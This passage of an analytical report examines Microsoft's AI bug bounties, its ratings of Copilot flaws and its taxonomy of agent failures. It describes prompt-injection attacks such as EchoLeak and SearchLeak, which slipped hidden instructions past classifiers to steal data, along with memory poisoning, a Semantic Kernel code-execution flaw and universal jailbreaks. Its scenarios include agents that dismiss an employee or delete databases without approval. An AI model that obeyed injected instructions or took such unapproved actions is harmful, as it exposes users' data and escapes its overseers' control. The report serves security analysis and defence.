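- any type of flaw for which Microsoft is "actively investigating broad mitigations"

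Most of these exclusions follow from the severity classification, but the last one gives Microsoft a lot of discretion. Prompt injection is a type of flaw that the company is trying to mitigate broadly. Microsoft evidently doesn't exclude all prompt injection, since it offers an award for it, but a researcher can't tell in advance which variants are excluded.

The exclusion of OpenAI's models fits badly with a policy that Microsoft announced in December 2025. Under Microsoft's *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025), any Critical flaw that directly affects the company's online services can earn a bounty, even if the flaw is in somebody else's code. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* attributes more than 300 extra reports and over $800,000 in awards to this change. The Copilot terms also cover third-party components,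 and the language model is surely the most important of these. The exception has a practical basis, since only OpenAI can retrain its models. But Microsoft can add its own filters around a model, so a jailbreak that gets past them is partly Microsoft's problem.

The terms encourage researchers to look for ways to steal another user's data, preferably without that user clicking anything. Researchers would earn nothing for finding hidden instructions that make Copilot quote a fraudster's bank account number, or for running 200 pairs of job applications through it to test for bias, though either could take as much work as finding a data leak. Even a way to test whether a record was in the training data, which would usually be rated Moderate, could earn up to $1,000.

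Microsoft used to rank its "Most Valuable Researchers" by points, which they could earn for valuable reports that had no bounty. Since July 2026, it has ranked them by how much bounty money they earn (Microsoft, 2026). It also publishes an unranked list of everyone who submits a valid vulnerability report, but someone who reports only biased or dangerous answers may not qualify for that list either.

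### Zero Day Quest

Microsoft's largest effort to attract AI researchers is Zero Day Quest, an annual hacking event for its cloud and AI products. It has an open qualifying round and a live event for invited researchers. The qualifying round for 2026 ran from 4 August to 4 October 2025, and Microsoft (2025) added 50 percent to awards for Critical flaws and certain high-impact scenarios. Microsoft planned to invite up to 45 people to its headquarters in Redmond, choosing from the round's top earners and researchers who had recently won large awards for cloud or AI flaws.

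Microsoft also ran a bounty programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace assistant, from 17 February to 18 March 2026. Only participants in the live event could earn awards. The programme covered the assistant in Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams and several other products, but not agents that users had built insecurely. Unlike the consumer programme, it paid nothing for moderate flaws. The advertised range began at $250, but the smallest award in the table was $1,250, so Microsoft may have copied the range from the consumer programme.

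These terms seem ungenerous for a product that can search a company's email and files. A prompt injection in the workplace assistant will often expose more data than one in the consumer version, but the highest award was the same for both. After the month ended, researchers could still seek a bounty for Critical flaws under the December 2025 policy.

Microsoft received more than 600 submissions for the first Zero Day Quest, in 2025, and awarded over $1.6 million of a possible $4 million. For the second contest, SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Paid Out $2.3 Million at Zero Day Quest 2026 Hacking Contest* reports about 700 submissions, about 80 high-impact vulnerabilities, and $2.3 million awarded from a $5 million pool.

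Microsoft has not said how much of the $2.3 million was for AI flaws. Microsoft's *Zero Day Quest 2026* gives only a combined count for cloud and AI, and most of the findings it describes are familiar from cloud security: exposed credentials, servers that attackers could trick into sending requests to other systems, and ways for one customer to reach another's data. Attacks on the models themselves therefore probably earned a small part of the money. Even a separate figure for AI products wouldn't show how much went to attacks on models, because it could include flaws such as a missing access check in Copilot, which can be exploited without attacking the model.

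The event's rules also make some AI flaws hard to demonstrate. Microsoft prohibits participants from extracting training data, model architectures or model weights. Yet it rates the theft of confidential weights as Critical in its severity classification, and it offers an award for inferential information disclosure, the category that includes such theft. A researcher who suspects that Copilot's answers could be used to copy its model would presumably have to show that the attack could work without completing it. This is much harder for model stealing than for a missing password check, because the researcher has to compare the copy with the original to know whether the attack has worked.

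### Twitter's bounty for bias

Microsoft chooses to exclude biased answers, but Twitter has run a bounty for bias. In 2021, it held a contest at the DEF CON hacking conference to find bias in an algorithm it had used to crop photos. Bogdan Kulynych won the first prize of $3,500 by generating artificial faces and altering them to see which ones the algorithm favoured. It favoured faces that looked slim, young and light-skinned.

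Twitter made this easier by publishing the algorithm's code. Contestants could run it as often as they liked, changing one feature of a face at a time and measuring the effect. By contrast, a recruiter who suspects that Copilot ranks women lower can only submit pairs of applications and count the results, without knowing whether Microsoft has changed the model partway through. A one-off contest also avoids some of the difficulty of setting prices, because the judges can choose the best entries without deciding how much to pay for each kind of bias.

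The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, published a study in 2022 of what efforts to find algorithmic harms could learn from security bounties. Algorithmic harms differ from security flaws in who notices them. A security researcher can find a data leak using two test accounts, but the people best placed to notice a biased ranking may be applicants who never see the software and have never heard of MSRC.

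### Who pays for jailbreaks

Microsoft's bounties also exclude jailbreaks, and other companies differ on how to handle them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) compares the options a researcher has after finding one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have both reported jailbreaks to AI companies, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers.

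| Company | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Bounty? | Conditions or drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | The company must accept the researcher, who signs a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic | Programme for the same weapons | Yes | The same |
| Anthropic | Programme for cyberattack jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model | No | Open to anyone; researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing |
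| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form inside the product | No | No way to describe the method, and no guarantee of action |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | No | No guarantee of a reply |
| Microsoft | The "AI derived harm" option on its reporting portal | No | MSRC decides whether the issue is in scope |

Anthropic began paying for jailbreaks of this kind in 2024, through HackerOne. Meta, like Google and SpaceXAI, excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability programme.

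Barton-Cooper and Gleave object most strongly to the non-disclosure agreements. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme need the company's consent to discuss even jailbreaks it has already fixed. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, but the agreements don't clearly allow researchers to warn the other companies. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, questions why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell an organisation about its flaws.

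They also complain that companies grade jailbreaks by criteria that researchers can't see, and that companies have a reason to grade them low because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. Researchers outside the bounty programmes may get no grade at all. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may ignore such reports because a written record could help someone sue them for negligence. This is possible, but their evidence is mostly about the companies' general fear of lawsuits, and understaffing would also leave reports unanswered.

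Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme, arguing that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. In ordinary security, disclosure depends on a fix. The researcher stays quiet for a few months while the company repairs the flaw, and publication then does little harm. But if a company can only block the exact prompts in a report, publishing the method could help attackers find a variant that still works.

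Some of their own evidence supports Google here. Research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in two of four leading models. These jailbreaks combined simple techniques that were already public. With so many, fixing one may not make much difference, and a company that paid for each could spend a lot on minor variations. But attackers can combine the same techniques, so keeping reports secret protects the public less than the companies' agreements imply. Anthropic's open programme for cyberattack jailbreaks also shows that at least one company thinks it can manage publication.

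Under Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal, agreements would still bar researchers from publishing harmful outputs and full prompts, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could warn governments and other affected companies. Bounty programmes would run all year. Eventually, an independent organisation would receive reports, grade them, alert every affected company and pay researchers from a fund provided by the companies.

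They also ask each company to publish its grading criteria and to let an independent expert hear appeals. Microsoft already publishes a table of its criteria for security flaws, so researchers can look up a likely rating and award before they start work. It has no equivalent table for Copilot jailbreaks, and its bounty terms don't provide for appeals to anyone outside the company.

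## How Copilot flaws have been rated in practice

Under Microsoft's published rules, a prompt injection that steals another user's data is Critical if it requires no action from the victim and Important if the victim has to click on something. Microsoft announced enough Copilot flaws between June 2025 and August 2026 to compare this rule with the ratings it gave.

### EchoLeak

The best-known of these flaws is EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace assistant. Researchers at Aim Security, a start-up, spent about three months working out how Copilot worked internally, and reported the flaw to MSRC in January 2025. An attacker only had to send someone an email with hidden instructions. When Copilot read the email, it followed the instructions, searched the person's internal files and passed sensitive data to the attacker. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals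 broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Copilot also hid the source of the instructions, so the victim couldn't trace what had happened.

Willison explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* (2025) that researchers had already found similar attacks in a dozen products. In those attacks, the attacker's instructions make a model look up private data and put it into the address of a link to the attacker's server. When somebody opens the link, the server records the address, including the data. EchoLeak worked without a click, so the victim's software must have requested the address automatically.

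Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the attack bypassed several of Microsoft's defenses in sequence. The email had to get past a classifier that looks for indirect prompt injection, and the stolen data had to get past a filter that removes links from Copilot's answers.

Microsoft rated EchoLeak Critical, consistent with its classification. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft gave the flaw a CVSS score of 9.3, but the National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public record, shows that they disagreed about two of the eight metrics. Microsoft decided that the damage could spread beyond Copilot and that there was a small loss of integrity. The database's analysts accepted neither point. Counting the spread beyond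 Copilot is enough to raise the score from 7.5 to 8.6.

Microsoft scored EchoLeak as needing no user interaction, but its victims may have had to ask Copilot something. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, contrasts EchoLeak with a later attack that didn't need the user to type a prompt, which implies that EchoLeak did. Goldman, however, describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background. If the Alliance is right, Microsoft doesn't count an ordinary question to the assistant as user interaction.

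Microsoft took about five months to repair the flaw. It attempted a fix in April 2025, found further problems in May and finished the patch that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, told Goldman that this was a very long time for such a flaw. Gruss attributed part of the delay to the difficulty of finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining a new type of vulnerability to them. Customers did not have to install anything, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers.

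### Twelve ratings and the click rule

The table compares 12 Copilot flaws. The scores are Microsoft's CVSS base scores, and the victim column comes from their user interaction metric.

| CVE | Announced | Victim had to act? | Rating the click rule predicts | Microsoft's rating | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32711 (EchoLeak) | June 2025 | No | Critical | Critical | 9.3 |
| CVE-2026-24307 | January 2026 | Yes | Important | Critical | 9.3 |
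| CVE-2026-26133 | March 2026 | Yes | Important | Important | 7.1 |
| CVE-2026-24299 | March 2026 | Yes | Important | Critical | 5.3 |
| CVE-2026-26129 | May 2026 | No | Critical | Critical | 7.5 |
| CVE-2026-26164 | May 2026 | No | Critical | Critical | 7.5 |
| CVE-2026-33111 | May 2026 | No | Critical | Critical | 7.5 |
| CVE-2026-42827 | May 2026 | Yes | Important | Critical | 6.5 |
| CVE-2026-42824 (SearchLeak) | June 2026 | Yes | Important | Critical | 6.5 |
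| CVE-2026-42895 | June 2026 | Yes | Important | Critical | 6.5 |
| CVE-2026-54130 | June 2026 | No | Critical | Critical | 9.8 |
| CVE-2026-24301 | August 2026 | Yes | Important | Critical | 8.8 |

The rule predicts six of the 12 ratings correctly. Someone who guessed Critical every time would have got 11 right.

The rule works for flaws that need no action by the victim, including all three that Microsoft announced on 7 May 2026. A Microsoft employee found the one in Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) and shares credit with an outside researcher for the one in Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26164 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). The third, in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-33111* (2026), affected Copilot Chat in the Edge browser. The rule also gives the right answer for CVE-2026-54130, but partly by luck. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-54130*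 (2026) describes a missing authentication check, an ordinary software bug that the AI classification was never meant to cover.

The rule fails for six of the seven flaws that require the victim to act. SearchLeak is the clearest example. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) gives it the same CVSS metrics as CVE-2026-26129, except that the victim has to act. That difference lowers the CVSS score from 7.5 to 6.5, but Microsoft rated both flaws Critical. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-42827* (2026) lists CVE-2026-42827 with the same metrics as SearchLeak, and STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42827* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated it Critical as well.

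The ratings of the two flaws from March 2026 are harder to explain, because Microsoft gave the lower rating to the flaw that was easier to exploit and had the higher score. Both attacks need the victim's help. The flaw in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) requires a complex attack and scores 5.3, yet Microsoft rated it Critical. Microsoft rated the flaw in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) Important, although the attack is simpler and the score is 7.1.

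CVE-2026-42895 is unusual because it involves no loss of confidentiality. Microsoft (2026) classed it as tampering, with a high loss of integrity. Microsoft must have decided that the attack performed privileged actions on someone else's behalf, but its one-sentence description doesn't explain what the attacker could change. A fuller account would have helped researchers understand how Microsoft distinguishes a false answer from a privileged action.

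It can even be unclear whether the victim has to act. Microsoft rated CVE-2026-24307 as requiring the victim to act, but analysts at the National Vulnerability Database did not, as CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24307* (2026) shows. The US cybersecurity agency CISA judged that attackers couldn't automate the attack, which fits Microsoft's rating better. The database's analysts gave this flaw the same values as EchoLeak on all eight metrics, so they may have had little more than Microsoft's brief descriptions to work from.

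### Why nearly every published rating is Critical

The table probably has so few Important ratings because of Microsoft's policy on publishing cloud flaws. Microsoft's 2024 promise to publish them covers only critical ones, so MSRC could rate a one-click Copilot flaw Important and finish handling it without listing it in the public catalogue.

The only flaw in the table rated Important fits this explanation, because it affected software on users' own devices. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists vulnerable versions of apps for Android and iOS, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (2026) names more than two dozen affected products, including Word, Outlook and Teams. Hidden instructions in an email or file could manipulate Copilot's summaries and lead users into a phishing attack. A misleading summary alone would be a content-related issue, but Microsoft also recorded a high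 loss of confidentiality.

In 2025, Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, reported that Copilot could summarise a file without leaving the usual entry in the customer's audit log, which records who has opened what. Microsoft rated the flaw Important and fixed it on its own servers, but issued no CVE and did not plan to notify customers. Korman argued that Microsoft should tell them, because companies rely on these logs to investigate data theft and meet legal obligations.

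Korman had the better argument. Customers needed to know that their older logs might be incomplete, even though they didn't need to install anything. The fix only affected new entries, so a company investigating an employee who had left before the fix could wrongly conclude that the employee hadn't read a file.

The publication policy doesn't explain why six flaws that needed action by the victim were rated Critical. CPO Magazine reports that SearchLeak was a chain of three flaws, none of them especially worrying alone, so MSRC may have rated the chain by its final outcome, as it would for Windows. MSRC may also be using its bug bar for online services, where exposing another customer's sensitive data can be Critical even if the victim has to click, or treating a click on a link as normal use. The policy could also influence the ratings, since staff who want to publish a cloud flaw have a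 reason to rate it Critical.

A Critical rating is less useful to customers for a Copilot flaw than for a Windows flaw, because there is no update to install. According to the SearchLeak entry, the CVE's purpose is "to provide further transparency". Automated tools don't always account for the fact that customers have nothing to install. In November 2026, GCVE's record still gave EchoLeak an estimated 7 percent chance of exploitation, higher than for about 94 percent of scored vulnerabilities, although Microsoft had fixed it 18 months earlier.

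### Ordinary bugs in Copilot

The number of published Copilot flaws has grown quickly. stack.watch's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* lists one for 2025 and 14 for 2026, up to 23 November. These counts slightly exaggerate the increase, because vuln.today's *365 Copilot Chat* lists at least two more from 2025 under a different product name. Some of the increase may also come from people looking harder for flaws.

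Only six of the 14 are command injections, the category Microsoft now uses for prompt injection attacks such as SearchLeak. The other eight have labels common in other software. Three are open redirects, where a trusted address sends the user to an untrusted site, and others involve missing or faulty permission checks. The command injections have an average CVSS score of 7.1, compared with about 9.3 for the rest. The labels are imperfect, because a command injection can also be an ordinary bug. Still, many of the most severe flaws in Copilot seem to have little to do with how a language model behaves. This may be one reason Copilot's bounty programme pays more for code injection than for prompt injection.

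### Semantic Kernel: from a prompt to running code

Prompt injection can also become an ordinary software bug when a model's output is passed directly to other software. Microsoft (2026) found an example in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building AI agents (AI systems that act through tools to reach a goal).

Microsoft's researchers built an agent that searches for hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model chose a search tool and passed it the word "Paris". The Semantic Kernel framework inserted that word into a line of code and ran the line to filter the list of hotels. An attacker who could influence the agent's input could make the model pass code instead of a city. The framework's developers had foreseen this danger and blocked a list of risky terms, but the researchers got around the list. With one prompt, they opened the calculator on the computer running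 the agent, which is a common, harmless way to show that an attacker could run other programs too.

This flaw is listed as CVE-2026-26030. RedGem, which reposted Microsoft's account, lists its CVSS score as 9.9. The developers fixed it mainly by listing what the filter may contain, such as comparisons and simple arithmetic, and rejecting everything else. Only agents that used a particular search feature with its default settings were vulnerable, and their owners could install version 1.39.4 without rewriting anything.

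Microsoft disclosed a second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, in the same post. Semantic Kernel lets agents run code in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the code from the rest of the computer. A developer had accidentally made a file-transfer function available to the model. Injected instructions could therefore make the agent copy a malicious program from the sandbox to the computer, where it would run the next time the user signed in. The fix removed the model's access to the function and added checks on where files could go.

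Microsoft's ratings system is well suited to these two flaws. Each has a known cause, a version number that separates vulnerable copies from repaired ones, and a fix that engineers can test. Customers can follow Microsoft's advice to update and to check their records for signs of earlier attacks. The following month, Microsoft (2026) described a similar attack chain that began with untrusted web content in AutoGen Studio, another of its open-source tools for agents.

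Neither fix changed the model. It may still follow the malicious prompt and pass code instead of a city, but the search tool won't run that code. Microsoft concluded that a language model "is not a security boundary" and that developers should treat anything a model passes to a tool as if an attacker had written it.

### Vulnerabilities or limits of AI

This view of the model also helps explain why Microsoft rejected John Russell's four reports about Copilot in January 2026. According to HackingPassion, one of the reports described how Russell had run commands in Copilot's sandbox.

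Although running commands on someone else's computer is usually one of the most serious things an attacker can do, a sandbox exists so that code can run there safely. Russell's commands apparently stayed inside the sandbox, while the Semantic Kernel attack got a file out. That difference justifies the different outcomes, as long as Copilot's sandbox is isolated and contains nothing belonging to other users.

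Russell had a stronger case about the upload filter. Microsoft had chosen to block certain file types, and Russell showed that the block didn't work. Microsoft answered that this gave no access to anyone else's data, which is similar to how it treats ways around User Account Control in Windows.

A finding can be both a real threat and a known limitation of language models, though TecnetOne presents the dispute as a choice between the two. EchoLeak depended on a known limitation, and Microsoft rated it Critical because the attacker could reach another person's data. Judging each report by its demonstrated impact can lead MSRC to reject a finding that later turns out to be part of a serious attack. Each of the three flaws in SearchLeak, for example, might have looked minor if a researcher had reported it alone.

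### Recommendations planted in memory

In February 2026, Microsoft reported a problem that doesn't fit its own ratings well. Some companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages, with hidden instructions in the links. Clicking a button opened an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt included a request for a summary, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first in future.

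Microsoft called this "AI Recommendation Poisoning" and found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) reports that the technique worked against Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok, among others. Microsoft warned that the technique could bias advice about health, finance and security without the user realising. It had added defences to Copilot and was still adding more.

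Microsoft does not appear to have given the problem a severity rating. The company behind the button takes no data, and a biased recommendation is a content-related issue. Microsoft could argue that saving an instruction to the assistant's memory is a privileged action taken for the user, in which case the required click would make the rating Important. But the assistant is allowed to save memories, just as it is allowed to write summaries, so the action may not count as privileged. A single biased answer may do little harm, but a planted memory could affect every later answer about which bank or clinic to use.

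Microsoft has probably rated a flaw that allowed both memory poisoning and data theft. In December 2025, researchers at the security company Varonis reported CoSnitch, an attack that could steal data from the consumer version of Copilot and poison its memory, according to Rankiteo's *Copilot tricked into telling reseachers how to hack itself*. CoSnitch is probably CVE-2026-24301, since Microsoft credits a Varonis researcher, among others, for that flaw in the web version of Copilot. If so, Microsoft took about eight months to announce it. Microsoft rated CVE-2026-24301 Critical but labelled it information disclosure, so the rating doesn't show how serious the company considers memory poisoning on its own.

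### What a fix changes

CoSnitch was at least the third serious attack on Copilot in 2026 that relied on a prompt the user hadn't typed. The first, Reprompt, came in January and affected the consumer version. The victim clicked a link that filled in a prompt, and Copilot then took further instructions from the attacker's server. The attacker could ask where the user lived or which files they had opened that day, and closing Copilot didn't stop the data theft.

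Microsoft patched Reprompt, and the Cloud Security Alliance reported that business customers were not affected. In June, SearchLeak used the same kind of injection as Reprompt against the business version of Copilot. The hidden instructions that spread between Word documents still worked after two fixes.

Gruss blames a basic design flaw in AI agents, which process trusted and untrusted data together. When Copilot answers a question about a worker's inbox, the model receives the worker's request and the emails as one text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it shouldn't. The Semantic Kernel developers could list the few kinds of code that a hotel search needs, but an email might contain too many different harmless sentences to list.

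Microsoft can use a classifier to look for malicious text, but an attacker can try many versions. If each email has an independent 1 percent chance of getting past the classifier, an attacker who sends 200 has about an 87 percent chance of getting at least one through.

Engineers can more reliably block the attack's next step, which is sending the data out. Willison argues that this kind of data theft is possible whenever a system combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. An assistant that can't read email or private files isn't much use at work, so engineers usually restrict how data can leave. They can test whether a particular route is closed, but Copilot has many features that load links, images and documents, and each new feature may open another route.

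Gruss thinks a lasting solution requires redesigning either the models, so that they better distinguish instructions from data, or the applications built around them. Until then, "fixed" in a Copilot advisory means that Microsoft has blocked a known route. Even blocking every route out of the company wouldn't stop attacks that only change Copilot's answers.

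## The taxonomy of failures in AI agents

In April 2025 Microsoft's AI Red Team published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues), which lists 27 ways in which AI agents can fail. One such agent is an assistant that reads someone's email, searches their files and sends replies. Microsoft's bug bars cover only flaws that somebody could exploit, but this taxonomy also includes accidents, as the 2019 one did. Kumar worked on both taxonomies. In June 2026 the red team published a second version with seven more failures.

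### How the red team made the list

Failure mode and effects analysis is an engineering method for finding weaknesses before they cause trouble. Engineers list how each part of a system could fail, then work out what each failure would do to the rest. In an engine's cooling system, for example, a seal might leak, which would lower the pressure and let the engine overheat.

To apply this to agents, Bryan and colleagues on the red team started from the World Economic Forum's definition of agents as "autonomous systems that sense and act upon their environment to achieve goals". This definition covers both a single agent that follows fixed steps when a user asks and a group of agents that watch for events and start work by themselves. They therefore looked for failures in five abilities that most agents share: making decisions, observing their surroundings, changing those surroundings, remembering,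 and working with other agents.

The team interviewed people outside Microsoft who build agents and consulted groups across the company, including MSRC. They also tried to make existing agents fail, reviewed code, and considered designs not yet built. In the white paper, the interviews come first, but according to Microsoft's announcement, the team began with failures from its own tests and used the interviews at the end to refine the list.

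The order matters a little because test results are better evidence than opinions about what might go wrong. Neither account gives the number of interviews or tests. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, which announced version 2, describes version 1 as "largely forward-looking", so its entries are best read as informed predictions.

### The 27 failures

Bryan and colleagues divide the failures into security and safety. In a security failure, the system loses confidentiality, integrity or availability, the same three properties that MSRC looks for. A safety failure affects "the responsible implementation of AI", typically by harming users or society. They also mark each failure as novel if it is unique to agents, or existing if other AI systems have it but agents make it more likely or more harmful. They leave out other known failures of language models.

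| Security failure | Novel or existing | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent compromise | Novel | An attacker gives an agent new instructions or replaces its model |
| Agent injection | Novel | An attacker adds malicious agents to a system |
| Agent impersonation | Novel | Other agents accept a malicious agent as one they already work with |
| Agent flow manipulation | Novel | An attacker stops, redirects or reorders the agents' work |
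| Agent provisioning poisoning | Novel | An attacker tampers with the process that creates new agents |
| Multi-agent jailbreaks | Novel | A jailbreak takes shape across several agents, so filters miss it |
| Memory poisoning and theft | Existing | An attacker plants instructions in an agent's memory |
| Targeted knowledge base poisoning | Existing | Someone plants false data in the documents an agent relies on |
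| XPIA | Existing | An agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads |
| Human-in-the-loop bypass | Existing | An attacker defeats a step that requires a person's approval |
| Function compromise and malicious functions | Existing | An attacker takes control of a tool the agent uses |
| Incorrect permissions | Existing | An agent has more access than its users, and someone exploits the difference |
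| Resource exhaustion | Existing | An attacker makes an agent use up computing resources |
| Insufficient isolation | Existing | An agent's actions reach systems they should not |
| Excessive agency | Existing | An agent with too much freedom does something nobody expected |
| Loss of data provenance | Existing | Data loses its labels, such as "classified", as agents pass it along |

| Safety failure | Novel or existing | What goes wrong |
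|---|---|---|
| Intra-agent responsible AI issues | Novel | A user sees harmful material in messages between agents |
| Harms of allocation in multi-user scenarios | Novel | An agent serves some users or groups better than others |
| Organizational knowledge loss | Novel | People forget how to do work they have handed to agents |
| Prioritization leading to user safety issues | Novel | An agent puts its objective ahead of people's safety or other systems |
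| Insufficient transparency and accountability | Existing | Nobody can reconstruct how an agent reached a decision |
| Parasocial relationships | Existing | A user becomes attached to an agent in a harmful way |
| Bias amplification | Existing | An agent absorbs a bias and repeats or spreads it |
| User impersonation | Existing | An agent passes for a human without disclosing that it is an AI |
| Insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent | Existing | An agent asks for approval without explaining enough |
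| Hallucinations | Existing | An agent presents false information as fact |
| Misinterpretation of instructions | Existing | An agent misunderstands a request and acts on the mistake |

Each entry includes a hypothetical scenario. In one example of agent injection, several agents make decisions by consensus, and an attacker adds ten more that always vote the same way. If the system started with seven agents, the attacker would control ten of the 17 votes. The original seven would still work properly, so testing them individually would not reveal the attack.

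The scenario for knowledge base poisoning requires much less skill. An agent helps write performance reviews using comments that colleagues saved during the year. One employee discovers that the comment store accepts entries from anyone, adds several favourable comments about themselves, and gets a better review.

The new safety failures include allocation and prioritisation failures. In the allocation scenario, an agent manages calendars for colleagues around the world. Nobody has told it how to balance their needs, so it favours users in the US, and people elsewhere end up working inconvenient hours. In a prioritisation scenario, an agent has to keep adding records to a nearly full database, so it deletes all the existing records to make room.

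A misunderstanding can have a similar result. A user discussing one record in a database table tells an agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table. In another of the existing safety failures, an organisation uses agents to help set annual rewards, and some employees sue for discrimination. The organisation can't explain the decisions because nobody set up the system to record them.

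Some entries labeled "novel" are less novel than the label implies. In the scenario for organizational knowledge loss, an agent keeps a company's financial records, the agent's provider goes out of business, and nobody at the company remembers how to produce the accounts. The same thing could happen with ordinary accounting software, and Bryan and colleagues call this failure a type of overreliance.

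The division between security and safety is also inconsistent. Deleting a database damages its integrity and availability, which fits the definition of a security failure, but Bryan and colleagues put both deletions under safety. They put their scenario for excessive agency under security. In it, a manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent uses its access to the personnel system to dismiss the employee without asking. No attacker is involved, and the main victim is the employee.

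Whether MSRC rates the failure depends on whether an attacker was involved. If an outsider used prompt injection to get the employee dismissed, MSRC could treat this as a privileged action on someone else's behalf and rate the flaw. If the agent chose dismissal without outside influence, MSRC would have nothing to rate, even though the employee would lose the job in both cases.

### The eight effects

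Bryan and colleagues also list eight effects that a failure might have:

- Agent misalignment: the agent pursues a purpose that its user or creator does not want.
- Agent action abuse: an attacker uses the agent's ability to act for a malicious task, while the agent keeps its original purpose.
- Agent denial of service: the agent can no longer do its job.
- Incorrect decision-making: a person or the system makes a wrong decision because of bad information or faulty reasoning.
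- User trust erosion: people lose trust in a system, process or organisation.
- Impact outside intended environment: the agent affects something beyond the limits its creator or user set.
- User harm: the agent's actions or output injure a user physically, psychologically or in some other way.
- Knowledge loss: a person, organisation or society loses knowledge or skills.

AI safety researchers often use "misalignment" to mean a fault in a model's goals that causes bad behaviour. In the taxonomy, misalignment is a result, which an attack or a flawed dataset can produce. Bryan and colleagues list it as a possible effect of all six novel security failures but of none of the four novel safety failures. That is odd, because their definition includes misalignment without an attacker. The agent that deleted the old records, for example, was arguably pursuing the goal it had been given, but surely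 in a way nobody wanted.

The listed effects do little to distinguish one failure from another. The taxonomy lists the same six effects for all six novel security failures and none for the 17 existing failures. No entry lists impact outside the intended environment as an effect.

### The memory-poisoning experiment

The white paper includes one experiment, in which the researchers built an email assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o model and gave it a three-part memory for procedures, past events and facts. The assistant could search this memory and chose what to add to it.

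The test data consisted of 30 emails. The assistant was supposed to reply to ten, ignore ten and notify the user about the other ten. The ten that needed a reply were all about the company's internal code and programming interfaces. Before the assistant received any of them, the researchers sent it one poisoned email secretly designed to make it remember to forward correspondence about code to an address outside the company.

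The attack worked in four out of ten cases. In the other six, the assistant replied without checking its memory, so it never read the malicious instruction. When the researchers changed the assistant's standing instructions to encourage it to search its memory before replying, the attack succeeded more than 80 percent of the time.

The success rates are weak evidence. If the ten cases were independent, four successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 17 to 69 percent. But the cases weren't really independent, since they all followed from a single poisoned email. The conditions also favoured the attacker, because every email that needed a reply was about the subject of the malicious instruction. The result therefore can't show how often such an attack would work against a commercial assistant, especially one with filters or a newer model.

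The experiment is better evidence of how the attack works. The researchers found that the attack had failed because the assistant had not consulted its memory. When they corrected this, the attack worked much more often. Any developer might make the same change to make the assistant more useful, but in this design it also made the memory more dangerous.

The researchers noticed no errors in how the assistant handled unrelated emails, so a company that tested only whether its assistant answered, ignored and flagged the right messages could miss the attack. Bryan and colleagues recommend requiring outside approval before an assistant saves anything to memory, and checking whether a stored item is relevant and accurate before the assistant acts on it. Approving every memory would be tedious, so users may prefer the second measure, but it works only if software can recognise a malicious instruction.

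If the assistant were a Microsoft product, the attack would probably be rated Critical under MSRC's AI severity classification, because the attacker takes another person's data without that person clicking anything. The rating in the published table is the same whether the attack works 40% or 90% of the time, although MSRC can also consider ease of exploitation.

### Why Microsoft revised the list

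One of Microsoft's four reasons for the 2026 revision was the sudden popularity of open-source software for building agents. OpenClaw, released in January 2026, gave rise to more than 2,100 agents within 48 hours. A security audit soon found 512 vulnerabilities, and over 1,800 exposed installations were leaking passwords and other keys within the first week. OpenClaw's marketplace for add-ons contained 336 malicious ones, some disguised as trading bots.

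Another reason was the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which has become the standard way to connect models to outside tools. MCP software received 99 CVE numbers in 2025. Companies had also started to use agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person would, and version 1 did not cover these agents separately. Finally, the red team had spent a year testing agents already in use.

| Failure added in version 2 | What goes wrong | Closest entry in version 1 |
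|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A component from another supplier contains written instructions that change the agent's behaviour | Function compromise |
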